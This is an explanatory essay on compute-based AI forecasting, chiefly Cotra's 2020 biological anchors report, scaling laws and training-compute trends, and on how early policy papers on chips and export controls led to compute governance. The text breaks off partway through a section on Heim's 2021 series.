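# How compute-based AI forecasting shaped compute governance

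## Training compute and how it is counted

Compute-based forecasting means predicting progress in artificial intelligence from the amount of calculation developers use to train their models. Its best-known product is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used estimates from biology, such as the calculation a brain performs in a lifetime, to guess how much an economically transformative machine would need. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power, or "compute". Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and both the United States and the European Union have written rules for models trained with more than a set amount of calculation.

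Forecasters and lawmakers both came to use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a stand-in for what the model can do. Whether lawmakers took this habit from forecasters, and what they overlooked if they did, depends partly on what training compute measures.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Before training, the model produces nonsense. Developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the second stage, post-training, they tune the model to follow instructions and improve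 particular skills such as coding.

Training a model consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions of numbers with fractional parts. Each of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training. Chip makers quote a different figure with almost the same abbreviation, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week of running at full speed. The American executive order of October 2023 set one threshold for the total FLOP used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster. The cluster threshold concerns what the owner could train, whether or not they have trained anything.

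### Counting operations, or counting chips

There are two ways to estimate training compute. The first works from the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where its one constant comes from. To process a token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. So a run costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

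$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens in pretraining. That gives $6 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11} \times 1.56 \times 10^{13}$, or about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the same figure that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

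The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, because it was small for the models they studied. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only their active parameters. An outsider who knows only such a model's total parameter count can badly overestimate its training compute.

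The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta measured 41% on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, 30,000 H100s perform $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second and need about 96 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, the total named in the 2023 executive order. The same calculation gives about 67 days of steady running for Llama 3.1 405B on its 16,384 chips. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of the real run, but the chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

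OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez and better known as "AI and Compute", applied both methods wherever it could. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, the hardware method (two graphics chips, five to six days, an assumed utilisation of a third) and a direct count of operations differed by less than 10%. Both gave around $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, some 80 million times less than Llama 3.1 405B. For another system, one estimate was about 40% higher than the other. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right only within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to plot a quantity that grows several-fold each year, but it may not be enough to tell whether a company close to a legal limit has crossed it.

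Deciding which calculations to include in the total is harder. Heim and Koessler, writing for regulators, advised counting only pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a model of this kind, while developers and their customers fine-tune so often that recounting each time would be a burden. This advice assumes that later stages will continue to use little compute. They also acknowledged that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By contrast, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total.

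### Scaling laws

Counting FLOP would interest only accountants if the total did not predict something. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that link a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. The error, or "loss", is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law in compute:

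$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is so small that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The curve's regularity impressed people. It held across runs that differed in compute by a factor of many millions, so a developer could use cheap experiments to estimate what an expensive run would achieve before paying for it.

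The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 had between 175 and 530 billion parameters but were each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

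This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they took the same amount of compute used for Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, and trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. They attributed part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to that team's method of using one fixed training schedule for every model and measuring losses partway through, which overstates the loss that a run planned for the shorter length would have reached. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

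Hoffmann and colleagues wrote their own law with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error added by too small a model, and the third is the error added by too little training. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has not held in every case. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly 39 tokens per parameter, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites work in which better data lowered the best ratio.

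Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ noticeably in quality, depending on how developers divide it between model size and training data. When developers use the best division, loss depends only on total compute, so a single number can describe a training run.

A scaling law describes a training run's prediction error, or loss. The concern is what a model with a low loss might be able to do, such as write malicious software, and a scaling law does not predict this. Even to forecast test scores, Meta's engineers had to add a second step, a curve fitted to older and smaller models that converted loss into accuracy. On one set of school science questions, the two-step forecast extended across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. It depended on having a test and a series of earlier models whose scores on it were already rising, so the same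 method cannot forecast an ability that no earlier model has shown. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because these correlations are loose, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, though they favour using it as a first filter.

### The trend lines of 2018 and 2022

Scaling laws let developers predict how much their models would improve with more training compute. Two studies of how fast developers were increasing that compute made AI progress seem to follow a law.

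Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (3.5 months in the first version of the text), a 300,000-fold increase. AI Impacts quotes them as saying that the 18-month doubling commonly associated with Moore's law would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same years. They chose compute partly because it was easy to measure, unlike new ideas or data. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth was about to stop, but did not claim to know how long it would last.

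Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the analysis with 123 systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months. They also identified a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onwards, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, whose compute doubled about every 9.9 months. In their view, the earlier study had fitted one trend to two different groups of models. The large-model trend is the weakest of their findings, as they admitted. It rests on 16 models that they chose by intuition, justifying the choice afterwards, and the uncertainty on the doubling time runs from under 8 months to 17.

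These differences in doubling time lead to very different forecasts. Over five years, the 2018 estimate of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while the 2022 estimates of 5.7 and 9.9 months multiply it by about 1,500 and less than 70, respectively.

The current estimate is close to the middle figure. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, the research organisation that several of the 2022 authors went on to found, put the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, in its update of 5 November 2026. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year and names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer runs. Longer runs may be the first of these to stop contributing. Epoch AI finds that training times have lengthened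 by about 1.4 times a year, and argues that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, a limit it expects developers to reach around 2027.

The trends in these studies depend on spending and engineering, and nothing guarantees that they will continue. Still, the studies were persuasive together because they showed compute rising steadily and error falling steadily as it rose. By 2024, policy writing was using the growth in compute as an opening argument. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, begins its case with the fact that the compute behind leading systems had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years.

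### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency also complicates the count. It rises each year as researchers find better architectures and cleaner data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The most widely used estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pretraining compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of roughly 2.7 times a year, which many authors round to 3.

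Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a model needed $10^{25}$ FLOP to train in 2022 and efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match it in 2024 with about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a ninth as much. A developer who used the full $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2024 would have an effective compute of $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2022 terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a hardware example: a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Anyone who monitors large clusters to detect a particular capability therefore has to monitor smaller ones as efficiency improves.

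The size of this correction is much less certain than the FLOP count it corrects. Across Ho's interval, two years of progress could be worth anywhere from 3-fold to 40-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two ways to define the gain, as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute. Its example of the first is OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on around a fifth of the training compute. It is also unclear whether one multiplier fits every run. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that innovations whose benefit is the same at every scale account for only about a tenth of the improvement at 2023 levels of compute. If most of the rest depends on the size of the run, a figure derived from large models will mislead when applied to small ones.

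Heim and Koessler consider effective compute one of the better proxies for risk but one of the harder ones to measure. An inspector with a cloud provider's records can add up the FLOP in a run. To convert that total into effective compute, the inspector would also need to know how the developer's methods compared with everyone else's in the reference year.

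## 2020: the biological anchors report turns compute into a forecast

To turn a growth rate for training compute into a forecast, someone must name the amount that would matter. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) did this by splitting the question of when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive into two: how much compute a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and in what year some developer could afford that much. TAI means AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost all remote work, scientific research in particular.

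She wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020. It grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei had co-authored the 2018 analysis of compute trends, but she stressed that the report's conclusions were hers alone. She released it on the forum LessWrong that September in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). In the post, she asked readers not to share the report's key graphics on social media. She wrote that the report might well contain errors and that its conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

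### Six anchors

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need. Cotra started from the idea that evolution and human upbringing had already produced general intelligence, and that one can estimate roughly how many calculations that took.

The lifetime anchor treats a person's upbringing as a training run. At Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed, about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to $10^{24}$ FLOP, only a few times the roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Her median for this anchor was ten thousand times higher, at $10^{28}$ FLOP. Part of the gap comes from the observation, repeated in CeSIA's *Forecasting* (a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre), that the things people build are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts. Part comes from Cotra's reasoning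 that if a run a few orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020 were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one that had made an enormous amount of money. She therefore cut off the low end of every distribution.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the calculations of every animal nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Her total of about $10^{41}$ FLOP implies a few thousand FLOP per second for each animal. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 mentorship project, Ahuja and Schmidt instead estimated the solar energy that reached the Earth and converted it to FLOP at the efficiency of a brain or a body. Their upper bounds were $6 \times 10^{40}$ and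 $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, at most a fivefold reduction, which hardly matters because even the lower figure is far out of reach.

Most of the weight went to three neural-network anchors, which take only the brain's speed from biology and derive the rest from machine learning. They use one formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second (for a language model, about three or four words). Cotra centred $F$ on $10^{16}$, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for the crudeness of 2020 architectures. $P$ is the number of parameters. She assumed that the ratio of computation to parameters would resemble that of existing networks, which gave a $P$ of about $3 \times 10^{14}$, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. $K P^{\alpha}$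 is the number of training examples such a model needs. Cotra took $\alpha$, about 0.8, largely from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

$H$, the "effective horizon length", is the amount of experience a model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A language model gets feedback on each next-word prediction almost at once, while a model learning to run a business might get none for months. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anything from one subjective second to several subjective years, so she divided the hypothesis into short, medium and long horizons. The short horizon ran from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 32. With around 22 trillion training examples, the formula gives $10^{16} \times 32 \times 2.2 \times 10^{13}$, or about $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, close to her short-horizon median of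 $10^{31}$.

She took both ends seriously. She guessed that models trained on short tasks could speed up or take over more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. A customer service model, for example, could be trained on internet text, then on transcripts of real calls, then on ratings of its own answers. But a transformative model might also need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection took many generations, each lasting years, to produce that ability.

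The genome anchor combines the two approaches. It keeps the brain-like running speed but assumes that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. Training then resembles evolution adjusting a genome. Because feedback on a genome's quality arrives slowly, the anchor assumes long horizons.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that the six anchors share 90% of the probability. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of them are much too low. The table gives Cotra's weights and medians and the rate at which she expected each requirement to fall. The last column is calculated from her figures. Secondary summaries, including CeSIA's, sometimes give medians that differ from hers by up to a factor of ten.

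| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Median requirement, 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | $4 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Genome | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | $10^{33}$ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | $5 \times 10^{33}$ |
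| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | $2 \times 10^{37}$ |
| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | $2 \times 10^{40}$ |

### From an amount to a date

To get from these amounts to a year, Cotra needed three trends.

The first was algorithmic progress, shown as halving times in the table. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers improve quickly on a benchmark they can test against, and nobody could test against a transformative task. She also capped the total improvement by 2100, at about 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

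The second was the price of compute. She estimated that a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020 and that the price would halve every 2.5 years. The third was willingness to spend. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which relies mainly on Cotra for these costs, the largest documented runs of 2020 cost a few million dollars each. She assumed that the most expensive run would reach $1 billion by 2025, that spending would then double every two years, and that its growth would slow once it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With American GDP at around $20 trillion and growing 3% a year, spending would reach that level in the early 2040s, at over $300 billion for a single run.

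For any year $Y$, the probability that transformative AI is affordable is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

$$\Pr(Y) = \sum_i w_i \, \Pr\big(R_i(Y) \le S(Y) \times E(Y)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of anchor $i$, $R_i(Y)$ is its requirement in year $Y$ (a wide distribution), $S(Y)$ is the most anyone will spend on a run, and $E(Y)$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys.

For 2025, the price of compute has halved twice, so a dollar buys $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and a billion dollars buys $4 \times 10^{26}$. Algorithmic progress has also reduced the lifetime anchor's median from $10^{28}$ to about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A billion-dollar training run therefore falls short of the lifetime anchor, the easiest to reach, by a factor of about 9. It falls short of the short-horizon anchor by a factor of about 8,000 and of the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, by a factor of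 about 13 million.

The regulatory thresholds set later are even lower. The European Union's $10^{25}$ FLOP is a thousandth of the lifetime anchor's 2020 median, and the $10^{26}$ in the American executive order of 2023 is a hundredth of it. Five years of algorithmic progress narrows the gaps only to about 370-fold and 37-fold. At the price Cotra projected for 2025, a developer would reach the European threshold for $25 million and the American one for $250 million. Taken at face value, her medians imply that models would cross both thresholds well before any became transformative.

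By 2036 the same arithmetic gives a run of about $45 billion that buys roughly $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. This is far above the lifetime anchor and close to the short-horizon median, which has fallen by then. The total probability therefore includes nearly all of the lifetime anchor's 5%, about half of the short-horizon anchor's 15%, and the low tails of harder anchors. By 2050 the run reaches about $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, enough to pass the medium-horizon and genome medians as well. These four anchors carry 60% of the weight, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors still require far more compute.

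Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) summarised the report's forecast for transformative AI as a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The 2025 figure was close to the roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP used to train Grok 4, which xAI released that July. Other forecasters had expected far less spending than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record on earlier questions) expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million, while Cotra expected $1 billion.

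Her trends after 2025 look much too slow. If spending doubles every two years and prices halve every 2.5 years, affordable compute grows about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI measures growth of 5-fold a year since 2020. Her algorithmic term adds 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, while Ho's team estimated roughly 2.7-fold for language models. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that a critic who compared the forecast with what happened found something similar. Alexander credits Cotra with getting scaling right when many of her contemporaries did not, but no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

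### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra revised her own dates in August 2022, before most of this evidence existed. She gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of around 2040. These were her personal probabilities, not the output of a rebuilt model, and she expected them to be volatile.

The most important reason was that she lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had thought it would have to automate science in general. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because such a model could speed up AI development and soon produce models that could do everything else. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Coding also suits short training horizons, because feedback is quick and there is plenty of past work to train on.

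The lower bar also weakened the case for long horizons. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would take a lot of compute. She saw little evidence in those two years that it now took little compute, but she had come to doubt that the first transformative models would need the ability. She therefore gave explicit weight to a seventh possibility, a training run using about as much compute as a GPT-style language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

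She also changed the trends, writing that her forecasts of algorithms, prices and spending had been simple trendlines "which I didn't put very much thought into". They did not allow for the money that useful AI products would attract into research, or for AI systems doing some of that research. After three corrections to her starting price, she concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed. With this change alone, the billion-dollar run of 2025 comes to almost $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, about equal to the lifetime anchor's median for that year. At the corrected price, $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would have cost far less than a billion dollars, so the earlier match with Grok 4 looks partly lucky.

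Some evidence favored later dates. Companies had been slower to build valuable products from language models than she had expected. She also counted the Chinchilla result as a reason for delay, which puzzled some readers because Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to get better models from the same compute. But she had fixed the size of the model by reference to the brain, and under the Chinchilla law a model of that size needed more data. One commenter objected that a discovery that makes training cheaper can hardly delay AI, and that if the anchors implied it did, she was relying on them too heavily. This seems right, at least for anyone who cares about what a model can do rather than how many parameters it has.

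Cotra was open about the pressures on her judgement. She had an incentive to revise slowly, because a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, which justified their choice of career, and for two years she had heard almost nothing but criticism that her dates were too late.

### What the model claims

The report's probabilities describe when some project could pay for enough compute to train a transformative model with contemporary methods, if algorithms, spending and prices continued on a business-as-usual path. Cotra wrote in the report that her forecasting model was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described affordable compute as a proxy, not a picture of what the technology would look like.

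Once a developer can afford to train one enormous model by brute force, someone will plausibly have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper method. The date when such training becomes affordable is therefore something like a latest date for transformative AI to arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and accepted that AI would almost certainly not be built in the way the calculation supposes and that developers would need more than compute.

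The model gives only a loose bound on the latest date for transformative AI. Cotra thought it would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, around 2025, because data, testing or regulation would probably hold developers back even if they could afford the compute. She thought it would underestimate the chance in the long term, around 2075, because someone would probably have found a different route by then. She expected these and other distortions to offset each other to some extent, so she used the output as a rough central estimate. Treating a latest date as a best guess is the weakest step in the argument, because it requires the obstacles she left out to cancel the shortcuts she left out, and nothing in the calculation shows that they do.

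The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the bound itself in 2021. He thought the first successful AI would probably use compute in a way nobody had yet thought of, and that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. An estimate of the compute that design needed therefore set no upper limit. Karnofsky replied that something close to existing designs was a strong contender for the first successful AI, and that brute force combined with decades of further invention did give a soft upper limit. Scaling has since gone much further than Yudkowsky predicted, which favours Karnofsky on this point but doesn't show that 2050 was the right year.

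The forecast also varies widely with the inputs. Karnofsky's median after reading the report was about 2060, but he knew several people who had read the same analysis and estimated 15 years or less. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls replacing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he considered more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why, if the method could produce either date, he did not admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

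### What a policy reader could take from it

A reader who skipped the caveats would still come away with a simple picture of AI progress, in which the main variable is training compute, which outsiders can estimate.

Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for general readers, frames the forecast as a question of how much training would cost and when someone could afford it. At Cotra's 2020 prices, a run at the lifetime median would have cost $100 billion and one at the short-horizon median $100 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output. In her model, the leading project spends tens of billions on a single run by 2036, which few organisations could afford. In 2022 she put only about a 15% chance on the first transformative model costing less than $10 billion to train, and a similar chance on its coming from a company worth less than 2% as much as the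 largest technology firms. Regulators would have few developers to monitor if only a few could pay for frontier training.

The report also gave dates, including a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which is within the careers of people now in government. Cotra thought the most robust conclusion was that the world might be "radically upended soon", soon enough to matter for ordinary planning, rather than any particular number.

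She did not propose controlling compute, and her practical conclusions in 2022 were mostly about recruiting and research priorities. But at least one reader raised the idea in a comment under the 2022 update. The commenter pointed out that every hardware-based model of AI progress treats access to large amounts of compute as the key constraint, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to control. The commenter also argued that an international limit on manufacturing a particular technology would have more precedent than the lockdowns of 2020.

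The same commenter noticed that the forecast did not account for such a policy. Cotra had not tried to model outside events that might halt normal progress in AI research. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that ignored regulation would be badly wrong even if it predicted prices well.

The report models algorithmic progress within each anchor using only a halving time and a cap. The compute requirement falls smoothly, at the same rate for everyone in the world, so a method that one laboratory keeps secret has the same effect on the forecast as one that anyone can download. Cotra did discuss breakthroughs that could make an impossible task feasible, and her spreadsheet lets a user set the probability that the requirement exceeds those of all the anchors, with separate values for the start and end of the period.

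The report barely discusses deployment, though it contains the numbers needed to estimate its scale. Training at the short-horizon median takes $10^{31}$ FLOP, and running the finished model takes $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. If the training run lasted a year, the same chips could then run about 32 million copies at human speed. One organisation would control an enormous amount of labour almost as soon as training ended. The forecast only gives the year in which "some AI project" could pay for the run, and that year is the same whether the project is a company, an army or a university, and whether it guards the finished model or publishes it.

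## 2018 to 2022: how compute became an idea for AI policy

When Cotra posted her draft report in September 2020, people had already been writing about computing hardware as a tool of AI policy for at least two and a half years. Her report therefore did not originate the idea, but it may have spread it or given it a new purpose. Reading the policy papers of 2018 to 2022 in order, and checking what each author relied on, is a rough way to test that.

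### Before the report: chips, supply chains and the AI triad

Accounts of AI's effects on society usually mentioned computing power as a cause of recent progress but said little more about it. Tim Hwang, a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, thought this was a mistake. He published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018, two months before Amodei and Hernandez released their trend in training compute. His example was a 2016 White House report that listed more powerful computers, bigger datasets and better algorithms as causes of the progress but discussed computing power only in passing.

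Hwang thought it mattered which chips people used, who made them and where. Chips were becoming more specialised, and the best chip for training a model was often a poor choice for running it on a mobile phone, which needs to save power, or in a vehicle, which needs an answer quickly. Governments already treated the chip supply chain as a matter of national security. Some new training methods also let developers use computation in place of data. For instance, a company with enough processors could train a farm robot in simulation and compete with firms that held long records of how real farm machinery behaves. Hwang expected this to favour companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had a great deal of computing power.

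He concluded that governments could influence AI through hardware, because its production was "more centralized, more able to be monitored" and harder to hide than the production of software or data. He named export controls and trade policy as existing tools, along with industrial policy to build up a domestic chip industry. He was concerned about surveillance, job losses and conflict between the United States and China.

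Hwang also doubted that the tool would last. Researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, or to apply what a model had learned in one field to another, and either might reduce the need for computing power. A government that restricted chips could push people to work harder on such methods by making them worry about access to hardware.

Hwang's evidence that computing power mattered was historical. In the ImageNet image-recognition contests of 2010 and 2011, teams using older methods never got their error rate below 25%, but AlexNet, a neural network, did so in 2012. Hwang inferred that neural networks could not have reached this level without enough computing power, even if the data had been available earlier. He could not say how much a given increase in compute would improve performance, because Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their scaling laws until two years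 after he wrote.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, became interested in chips through trade and defence. CSET was founded in January 2019, and its subjects include advanced computing (Daniels and Chang, 2021, *National Power After AI*). In December 2019, Saif Khan, in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, identified photolithography machines as the point in the supply chain where China was most dependent on others. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and China needed them to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or less. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential ones, though some of the related research took place in the United States. Controls would work only if these countries coordinated them.

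In April 2020, Khan and Alexander Mann explained in CSET's *AI Chips* why these chips are essential for large-scale AI. According to Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, which he updated until 2024, they found that AI chips were ten to a thousand times faster than general-purpose processors for machine learning, and that training a large model could cost up to $1 million. Khan and Mann left the supply chain and the best targets for export controls to other papers. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a shorter brief for policymakers, referred readers to Khan's 2019 paper and to Carrick Flynn's recommendations on export controls for AI.

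CSET said openly that the strategic aim was to keep China reliant on the United States and other democracies for state-of-the-art chips. Khan needed to know only that advanced AI depended on advanced chips and that few companies could make them, so the argument required no view on when transformative AI would arrive or how many FLOP it would take.

Dieter Ernst made the same point in *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2020), a report for a Canadian think tank. He wrote that success in AI depended on specialised chips as well as on data and algorithms. The report drew on field research he did in 2019, in cooperation with Tsinghua University, while studying the difficulties China faced under American export restrictions.

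In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, published by CSET in August 2020, a month before Cotra's draft, Ben Buchanan gave data, algorithms and computing power a lasting name, the AI triad. He summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The White House had named much the same three ingredients four years earlier, but Buchanan offered them to national security officials as a way to organise decisions. Someone who thinks of AI as three inputs will naturally ask which of them a government can influence. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a CSET article for a wider audience, he argued that policymakers paid a lot of attention to data and algorithms but neglected computing power.

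Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021. In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he listed the central role of computing power among the hypotheses he held when he arrived but could not prove to anyone. His 2020 paper supports this recollection, which on its own could be hindsight.

Researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI, the intellectual community Cotra belonged to, were also interested in hardware and in monitoring compute before her report. Heim's reading list includes a 2014 attempt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, to find out how the world's computing power was distributed. It also includes a 2017 essay by Gwern Branwen on how governments might slow Moore's law, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which made recommendations on secure hardware. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April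 2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote that laboratories rarely reported their training compute because standards were lacking, and urged them to start reporting it in more detail.

### Heim's series joins two literatures

The clearest link between the report and compute governance is Heim, a computer engineer. He spent about 300 hours on a four-part series during a 2021 summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. He called the work exploratory and was more confident about hardware than about what it meant for AI timelines. His two mentors were Ashwin Acharya of CSET and Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant.

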